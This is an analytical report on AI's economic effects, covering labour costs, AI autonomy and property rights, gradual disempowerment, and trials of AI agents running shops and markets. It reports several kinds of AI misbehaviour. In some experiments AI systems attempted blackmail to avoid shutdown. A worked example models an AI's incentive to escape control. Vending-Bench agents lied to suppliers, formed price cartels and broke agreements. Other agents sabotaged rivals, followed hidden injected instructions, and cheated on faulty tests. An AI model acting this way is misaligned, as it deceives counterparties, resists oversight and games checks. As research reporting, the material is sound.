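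AI research is a more specific example, because an AI researcher would run on the same chips that a laboratory needs for its experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human researcher, because the human can think without using any chips. If the AI's ideas were better, it would be worth giving up some experiments to run it.

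Scarce computing power can keep people in work without keeping them well paid, because a bookkeeper's pay can't exceed the cost of having AI do the same work, as in Restrepo's model. If that cost starts at $40 and halves every year, it is $5 after three years. Scarcity is therefore a reason to expect that people will still have work, as long as valuable uses for computers keep growing faster than the supply, but it is little help in predicting whether they could live on the pay.

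### Where businesses use AI first

Based on cost, businesses will probably adopt AI first for frequent computer tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm. They will probably adopt it last where a rare mistake could ruin someone and the law requires a professional's signature. Many exposure scores ignore these differences. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) is an exception, because it counts a task as exposed only if current technology is good, reliable and cheap enough to do a meaningful part of it. It also rates each task separately for each country, which matters because many uses of AI that pay in the United States would lose money where a clerk earns $3 an hour.

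Freelance work is an early test because a client who switches to AI has nobody to dismiss and little to reorganise. AI should replace small, simple jobs first, and it seems to have done so. In early 2026 Upwork told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The data firm Vollna found that postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026 entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent, while the whole market fell by 19.1 percent. The general decline suggests that AI wasn't the only cause.

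These falls can happen even though AI fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, because the judges there require professional quality and some customers may not. A café owner who wants a poster may accept a worse one if it is free. A forecaster therefore needs to know how good the work has to be for the customer, which professional tests don't measure.

Demand has grown for other kinds of freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies profit from such projects, but the finding fits the pattern of small jobs disappearing while larger ones remain.

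Dates are much harder to forecast than the order, because the price trend covers only one of the costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same performance will cost less than $12 per project a year later, but the agent would still fail five projects out of six.

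## How would the effects differ if AI systems operated on their own account?

The insurer in the cost example decides whether to use an AI agent, pays for it and keeps whatever it saves. Most forecasts of AI's effects assume an owner like this. If AI systems kept their own earnings and chose how to spend them, the economy might grow just as fast, but much of the new income would belong to the AI systems rather than to people.

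### Working alone is different from having no owner

An AI system becomes more autonomous as it does longer and more skilled work without supervision, but it becomes independent only if nobody can effectively overrule it or take back what it earns. An AI agent that spends a week rewriting a bank's software is in much the same position as a vending machine, which works all night unsupervised but whose owner collects the money in the morning.

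A system can also be under close formal supervision without any person making its decisions. For example, an official might approve everything an AI system recommends because they don't understand the recommendations well enough to reject any. The table compares the two kinds of system on four points.

| | Human-directed system | Independently operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims? | Its owner or user, within limits set by the developer | In practice, the system |
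| Who keeps the earnings? | The owner | The system, which can spend them on computing power or copies of itself |
| Who can stop it? | The owner, the company that runs the computers, or a court | Perhaps nobody, unless it runs out of money or loses its computers |
| Who is liable for harm? | The owner, user or developer | Perhaps nobody, unless victims can claim the system's property |

Today's commercial agents mostly fit the first column, but their aims are already hard to trace to one person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's goals come from its training, its instructions, the user's request and its stored memories, and that no person controls or sees all of these. In some experiments, AI systems have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues conclude that AI systems already pursue goals of their own. But such a system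 still counts as human-directed here as long as people can switch it off and take its earnings.

Liability can fail even when every system has an owner. In a story that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that authorised the route. A court could make somebody pay, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada, but it would first have to find out whose agent was responsible.

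### What happens if owners stay in charge

If people keep control of AI, its effects depend largely on what the owners want. The growth models suggest that automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse, an April 2025 essay series, that automation would also make money a more reliable source of power.

Today, an investor with a billion dollars who wants a new drug has to find gifted chemists, judge their ability without being a chemist, and persuade them to take the job. Anyone with enough computing power could copy a gifted AI chemist, which would not turn down dull work. People who start with money would then get results more easily, and those with only talent would lose their main way of overtaking them. In the best outcome that Drago and Laine expect by default, everyone lives well, but a family's position may depend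 on whether a relative once worked at OpenAI.

Governments might also have less reason to look after their citizens. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools because educated workers earn more. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would lose that reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil.

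Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries come to rely on taxes on AI companies as these two rely on oil. That part of their forecast is easy to check, but a government could depend on such taxes and still treat its citizens well.

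The history of oil states shows how widely the results can vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

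The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, explain such differences partly by the fact that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the government could detect most plots early and use drones against any it missed.

### Competition, taxes and votes

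Part of the comparison with oil is weak. The owner of a cheap oil field makes large profits because rivals can't copy the field, but rivals can copy AI abilities. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, so customers may receive most of the benefit, rather than AI companies. But lower prices do little for people with no income. Profits might also move to the owners of whatever stays scarce, such as chips, land or electricity.

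Governments can tax those owners. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 60. The table shows what share of capital income a government would have to transfer to workers to keep their total at 60 after automation. (All the figures are invented.)

| Total income after automation | Paid as wages | Paid to owners | Share of owners' income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
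| 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 5% |

If AI makes the economy much larger, a modest tax would protect workers even if almost nobody earned a wage. If it mainly replaces workers without raising output, protecting them would require a tax of half the owners' income. These rates are on top of existing taxes and assume that owners don't move their companies abroad or invest less.

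Whether governments would choose such a tax is harder to predict. Drago and Laine cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which finds that large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But keeping people out of poverty in a rich economy would take much less redistribution than making them equal. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a tax on the tokens that AI models process before losing the incentive to do so. Part of its evidence is the false claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

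Voters who no longer work could still demand a share of the wealth. Pensioners don't earn wages, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

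This is the best evidence against the pessimistic forecast for democracies, but it is incomplete because oil never replaced their soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse an unlawful order. It also applies only to countries that have AI income to tax. Drago and Laine expect few governments to pay a basic income to foreigners, so wealth could depend even more on where someone was born. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also warns that power would become more concentrated internationally unless patterns of ownership change.

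### Humans and machines as rivals for resources

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and make choices, and machines as objects in which people invest. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats both as entities that supply work and use resources to maintain and multiply themselves. Food for people and electricity for machines play the same part in the paper's equations.

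*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business account for general readers, defines an intelligent agent as a computer system that acts autonomously, senses its surroundings, can affect them and has goals. An agent doesn't have to be conscious.

In a simple version of Korinek's model, total output is

*Y* = *T*<sup>*a*</sup> × (*H* + *M*)<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

where *H* is the work people do, *M* is the work machines do, *T* is a fixed supply of something both need, such as land, and *a* is the share of output that goes to the landowners. The formula resembles the economy before the Industrial Revolution. As Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, population then tended to grow until most people earned barely enough to live on, because the land did not grow with it. Wages rose far above that level only when technology improved faster than the number of workers. Machines could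 bring back the old pattern, since factories can multiply much faster than families.

Suppose *a* is one-third, and companies keep building machines until a new one earns just enough to pay for its upkeep. If machines then become twice as productive for the same upkeep, output in the model quadruples but hourly pay for human work halves. After three such improvements, output is 64 times as large and hourly pay is an eighth of what it was.

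People's living standards then depend on who owns the land. If people own it, they receive a third of the much larger output, and the machines earn only their upkeep. Korinek describes machines in this position as "emancipated but broke". If the machines own the land, people have only their falling wages. People could be rich in the first case and unable to afford food in the second, even with similar output and wages.

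If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek finds that human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Machines have no effective property rights, so people own everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
2. Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
3. Human work remains essential for something the machines need.

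The second condition looks unlikely, because people and machines both need land and energy. The third would hold if, for example, only people could repair the factories that make chips, but robots might eventually do that too. In this model, human survival could therefore depend on property rights.

An economy in which machines produce only for other machines could function well. The reader of Binder's series asked who would buy the output of robot factories, and other machines could. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways for machines to gain resources. They might earn more, save more patiently, use their intelligence to get better terms, or take things, as a computer virus takes over processing time.

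If AI systems' only advantage were that they saved more than people, their share of wealth would grow slowly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest their whole return of 10 percent a year, while people earn the same return and spend half of it. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 99 years. A 50 percent tax on their returns would stop their share from growing. Giving an AI system a small fortune would therefore not quickly make the rest of humanity poor, but a much higher return or a theft could greatly shorten the process.

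Korinek suggests that large technology companies are an early example of such agents. They absorb growing amounts of money and electricity, and their shareholders have little control. The Darden School of Business reports that they spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. But people own and run these companies and can sell their shares, so the example shows at most that an organisation can grow without close control by its owners. The model's population forecast is also doubtful because it assumes that people multiply when they have more resources, whereas birth rates in modern societies have mostly fallen as incomes rose.

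### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a more detailed forecast of an economy in which the new workers are not human. An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan brains and run the models cheaply before anyone builds equally capable AI by other means.

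The most important difference between an em and an ordinary worker is that an em can be copied. If a good lawyer earns $200 an hour and the computer for another copy costs $5 an hour, somebody will make another copy. Copying continues until competition pushes the wage down to nearly $5, which is subsistence for an em. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Typical ems would think roughly a thousand times as fast as humans.

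Hanson thinks this economy might double every month or so, partly because growth has sped up sharply twice before. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times as fast with the change to farming, and about 67 times as fast with the change to industry. If the next speedup falls in the same range, the doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. Two earlier changes are very little to extrapolate from. Hanson's doubling time is also much shorter than the year or so that Binder estimates for an automated economy without new inventions.

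Almost no humans could compete for work, but humans would begin by owning most of the wealth. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 in shares would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings, insurance or charity would have nothing to live on. The whole period might last only a year or two, so governments would have little time to help.

AI has so far developed differently, through training on text and other data, so we can learn little about today's agents from Hanson's predictions about ems' friendships and working habits. His wage argument applies to them much better, because it requires only workers that others can copy cheaply. If competition keeps the earnings of AI systems close to the cost of their computers, that may also protect people, because the systems will have little money left to buy everything else.

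### How people could keep their titles and lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a case between full human control and independent AI. In this case, people still hold office, vote and own shares, but competition slowly removes their influence. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or even seeking it.

The argument is that institutions serve people as well as they do because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. When AI can fill these roles, organisations that still wait for human decisions fall behind those that don't. The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that have automated their work can use their profits to lobby for more automation, and AI-written news can help make that policy popular.

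*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that for this to be permanent, people would have to lose both practical influence over important aims and every realistic means of getting it back. A country that uses AI to write its laws would not meet this condition if voters could still reject the laws.

How fast competition pushes people out of decision-making depends on how much their involvement slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one lets AI make every decision while the other waits for human approval. If, to use invented rates, the first grows by 12 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, the second still has 41 percent of their combined business after 20 years. If the first grows by 30 percent a year instead, the second has only 16 percent after ten years. Governments would have decades to pass a law requiring human approval if the advantage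 of removing people were small, but might not if it were large.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* probably makes the strongest objection. Competition rewards owners for letting AI work without interruption, but not for giving up the profits. An investor can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own everything it earns. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, most people might lose power to a small group of owners and officials rather than to AI systems.

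That group would also have good reason to keep its power, and could ask honest AI advisers what was happening. A gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond. The author guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from AI with bad aims are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite having solved the technical problem of making AI do what people intend.

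In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors replied that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do. Another participant pointed out that AI advisers might faithfully follow bad preferences, since someone who would rather not think about losing control may prefer an AI system that doesn't mention it. But owners who know little can still sell their shares or replace the management, and they usually receive the profits. They would have to lose those powers too before they lost everything.

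*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how this might happen. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell systems that flatter their users. People come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects, and they dismiss anyone who warns against this. Each step resembles something people already do, but the scenario requires most owners to make the same mistake for years.

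In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People might instead organise, strike, vote for bans or refuse to use the technology. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major conflict before such AI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Resistance doesn't always succeed, but the possibility of it is a good reason to expect several possible paths, including reversals, rather than a smooth decline.

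### Should AI systems own property?

In the same discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said that the most important condition keeping people in control, and the one likely to fail first, is that AI systems have no strong legal rights, such as the right to own property. People now keep the income from AI because the law doesn't let an AI system own anything. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but other governments could decide differently.

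The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made the best-known case for such rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that letting AI systems with their own goals own property, make contracts and sue for damages would make people safer. They reason that a system with no rights has nothing to gain by cooperating or to lose by resisting. If it could earn and keep money, it would have a reason to trade peacefully and to protect the legal order that made trade possible.

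Suppose an AI system values escape from human control at 100 and deletion at zero (the figures are invented). It has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and people will delete it if it fails, so an attempt is worth 10 to it. Obedience without pay is worth nothing, so it tries to escape. If obedience brings property worth 30, it stays. But if its chance of escape rises to 40 percent, an attempt is worth 40 and the property is no longer enough. Property rights therefore prevent escape attempts best while the system is too weak to have much chance of success. For them to keep working, the gains from trade would have to grow as fast as the system's power.

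Trade might also benefit AI systems without supporting people. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle behind Simon's forecast about jobs. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee people could make a living from trade. His model also gives a direct reason to oppose Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since denying AI systems property is one of only three conditions under which people survive in the long run.

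Both arguments could be right, because property rights for AI systems might reduce the risk of violent conflict in the near future while making it easier for people to lose their wealth later. A limit on how much land or energy AI systems may own could reduce the second risk, and Korinek's policy options include reserving some property for humans. The limit would work only if people could enforce it against systems that might be cleverer than they are.

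There is also a moral argument for AI rights. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma can't vote, own property or choose to sign a contract, though other people's decisions determine how she lives. If such a system had interests of its own, denying it any say could be unjust even if people profited from it. Whether any AI system has such interests is disputed, but Salib and Goldstein's safety argument doesn't depend on the answer.

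Arbel and colleagues, including Salib and Goldstein, have since proposed a more limited arrangement called the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. The law would recognise only actions that carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate, so a court could trace each action to the A-corp's owners.

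The certificate would help solve the puzzle in the story about the home internet connection. The A-corp would also have money to lose, which its AI managers would need for computing power. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the managers to avoid fines and keep out systems with different goals. A-corps that chose badly would eventually go bankrupt.

An A-corp is nominally directed by humans, but its owner might be a pensioner with a few shares, while its AI managers decide everything for years. Competition would favour A-corps that are good at gathering resources, whether or not their owners benefit. Much would depend on whether owners could still dismiss the managers and pay themselves the profits. Shareholders in ordinary companies can do this collectively, even when none of them understands the business.

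### Which case is easier to forecast?

The best argument that human-directed AI is more predictable is that economists have decades of data on the people in charge, including how owners invest, how voters respond to unemployment and how companies react to taxes. In the next few years, most AI systems will probably have owners who want profits, so ordinary forecasts about costs and wages should apply. An independent system might have goals that no investor or voter has ever had, which would make those data less useful for predicting its behavior.

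The best argument that independent AI systems would be easier to predict is that political choices make the effects of human-directed AI hard to forecast. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income and very different results, and a change of government can reverse a tax within a year. Independent systems that competed for resources might behave more predictably because wasteful ones would lose out, which is Bostrom's argument from economic rationality. This argument helps explain why Korinek and Hanson can reach definite conclusions about wages with so few assumptions.

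That regularity would be of limited use to people. A forecaster might correctly predict that independent systems would buy more computers and energy, but not know whether they would leave enough land for farms. The models are also simple partly because they leave out wars, laws and collusion between AI systems. Human-directed AI therefore seems easier to forecast for the next decade or so, but the advantage is much less clear over a century.

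Some forecasts depend little on who is in charge. If machines can do all work cheaply, output should rise and the market value of human work should eventually fall, whether the machines belong to people or to themselves. Forecasts of household income are much less secure. If someone gives a 90 percent chance that ordinary families will be five times as rich, and a 10 percent chance that they will have nothing, the average is 4.5 times today's income, which describes neither outcome.

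People would have some warning of a law that let AI systems own property, because lawmakers would have to debate it and the date it took effect would be public. If owners slowly stopped understanding their systems well enough to overrule them, no public record would show when that happened.

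## What have AI agents done when left to run businesses and trade?

Most forecasts about AI systems that run businesses rely on models or thought experiments, but since 2025 companies and researchers have also run trials. They have had AI agents manage shops and simulated vending machines, and bargain on behalf of real customers. All these agents had human owners, so the trials test how well AI works without supervision, not what it would do with economic independence.

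### A shop in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose what to stock, set prices, looked for products online and answered customers in the office chat system. Andon Labs staff refilled the fridge for an hourly fee.

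The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Around April 1 it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

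The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better second phase. Newer models ran the shop, with access to a web browser, customer records and a list of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Adding an AI manager helped less. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

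The agents remained easy to trick. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters tested another version, starting it with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

People still approved purchases, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. An ordinary owner would have to count that help as a cost, so the later profits don't show that such a shop would be profitable. Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine before costs.

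### A simulated year of vending

Researchers can use a simulation to give many models the same business, while a real shop produces one result at a time. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated orders as delivered before they had arrived and then couldn't stock the machine. After about 18 simulated days, it emailed a notice that the business was closing, and it later complained about "unauthorized fees".

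Newer models rarely give up so early. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and averages the scores from five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with roughly $8,000 in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July.

An AI agent can score well and still be a worse choice for a business than ordinary software. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and cost money to restock on every trip. Four of the agents did worse than a program that orders stock by fixed rules and costs almost nothing to run.

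Opus 5 also made its money partly by cheating. It invented rival bids to get better prices from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a competitive version of the test, three models ran rival machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under false names. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it undercut them by charging $2.14.

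The table shows approximate final balances and how often each model broke an agreement, from a Japanese summary by TechFeed.

| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

Some news reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give $11,182 as Opus 5's result here, but that was its score when it ran a machine without rivals. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

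Newer models have become better at running the business, but not steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 deceived less than earlier Claude models and also earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5, which formed price cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, as a step back. Honesty doesn't have to lower earnings, though. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on Sam Altman, who heads GPT-5.5's maker, OpenAI.

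It's unclear how much of this behaviour would carry over to a real business. Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 5 deceived less than the company's other recent models. An agent might treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed, but Petersson argues that nobody has shown models can reliably distinguish a simulation from reality.

### Agents that shop and bargain for people

If customers also use agents, the agents' habits will affect which businesses succeed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, studied this in a simulated market where up to 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as parking.

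Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average. The simulation values the meal at twice that, $40, if the meal and the restaurant meet all the customer's requirements, and at nothing otherwise. A customer who pays $18 and gets everything they required is $22 better off. If the restaurant lacks the parking they needed, they are $18 worse off.

Some agents came close to the best possible result when they received a list of the three best matches. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

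The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. A customer may lose very little by accepting a decent first offer, but if most customers' agents do this, a restaurant gains more from responding faster than from improving its food.

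The models were from 2025, and the simulated businesses couldn't learn from experience. Real restaurants would soon notice that quick replies win orders, which would make the problem worse, but a marketplace could remove most of the advantage by holding all offers back and delivering them together. Some of the models were already hard to manipulate. Fake reviews and hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business.

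Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and couldn't intervene once trading began. In a week the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard for an employee who already owned the same model.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, randomly assigning each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

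People didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the price gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But if better agents cost more, richer people could get slightly better prices on everything they buy, and customer satisfaction surveys might not reveal it.

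### Agents that hold money

Andon Labs has since moved from vending machines to AI-run shops and cafés, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna has a budget and a company card (Trend Hunter, *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market*, 2026). Luna posted job adverts, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. The co-founder describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Shopifreaks, *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores*, 2026).

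That is true of daily decisions at most. People do the physical work, a company, not Luna, formally employs the workers, and whoever issued the card can cancel it. According to Distill Intelligence, another of the firm's agents, Mona, has made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) and lost money on an event in return for publicity. Such sales figures show that an agent can take orders and spend money, but not that it earns enough to cover wages, rent and its own computing costs.

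Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, is the most famous AI system with money of its own, though its success was mainly in publicity. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. It promoted a joke cryptocurrency that someone else had launched, and its holdings rose above a million dollars on paper. But Ayrey controlled the wallet, and the money came from a gift and from speculators, not from useful work. To show convincingly that an agent supports itself, someone would need to produce accounts in which payments from customers covered all its costs, including computing.

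### Markets that are open or sealed off

Luna deals with real customers, so its mistakes cost real money, while a bankruptcy in Vending-Bench hurts nobody. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify markets in which agents trade with one another. They call such a market permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they can't. They also distinguish markets that someone designed from those that grew up as people started using agents.

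| | Sealed off | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A simulation such as Vending-Bench | A trial with real goods, such as Project Deal |
| **Unplanned** | Agents that trade among themselves because dealing with people is awkward | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets |

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect an unplanned, open economy of AI agents to emerge unless people act to prevent it. They worry that a crisis among agents could then spread faster than anyone could react. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading was at least partly responsible. If agents also ordered food and booked freight, a similar collapse could leave shops without deliveries.

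A completely sealed market would be useless, because nobody outside could benefit from it. A partial barrier might work, for example if agents used their own currency and people limited how quickly it could be converted into dollars. People could also receive equal amounts of this currency for their agents to spend, which might reduce the kind of inequality seen in Project Deal, though a better agent would still bid more skilfully.

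No single company or user can seal off the market. If one firm kept its agents away from real customers, its rivals could take the business, and the risk of a crisis would hardly change. The proposal therefore needs a law or an agreement among many firms, so predicting whether it will happen partly means predicting politics.

### Effects that appear only in groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments on agents that share a market or a computer system. In one, between three and eight agents sold the same product and had the same costs. Economic theory predicts that such sellers will undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel for messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the cent by watching a public price list, which would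 be hard to prosecute as a conspiracy.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of the project the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they kept checking whether their jobs could start. This is sensible for one agent, but when they all did it, their requests blocked the system. In one run, it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

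In another test, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They quickly began to sabotage one another, locking accounts and writing software that shut down their rivals' work. Newer models usually settle the conflict. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, whereas in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

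AI agents still have difficulty sharing information. Anthropic gave each of four agents part of the evidence for a decision, so that they had to combine what they knew to find the better option. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups using the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time.

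### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents respond to cheating by teammates. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

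When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who had seen a cheating submission accepted, 94 percent then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

Part of this effect came from the instructions. Agents in teams also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 44 percent cheated, even though they had seen no one else's code. Seeing a teammate's cheat succeed also had a large effect. A later experiment kept the sentence and varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents were shown. Showing one instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 percent with the older GPT-4.1.

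Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system marked the cheat as accepted. Twenty percent of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 82 percent when the warning came afterward.

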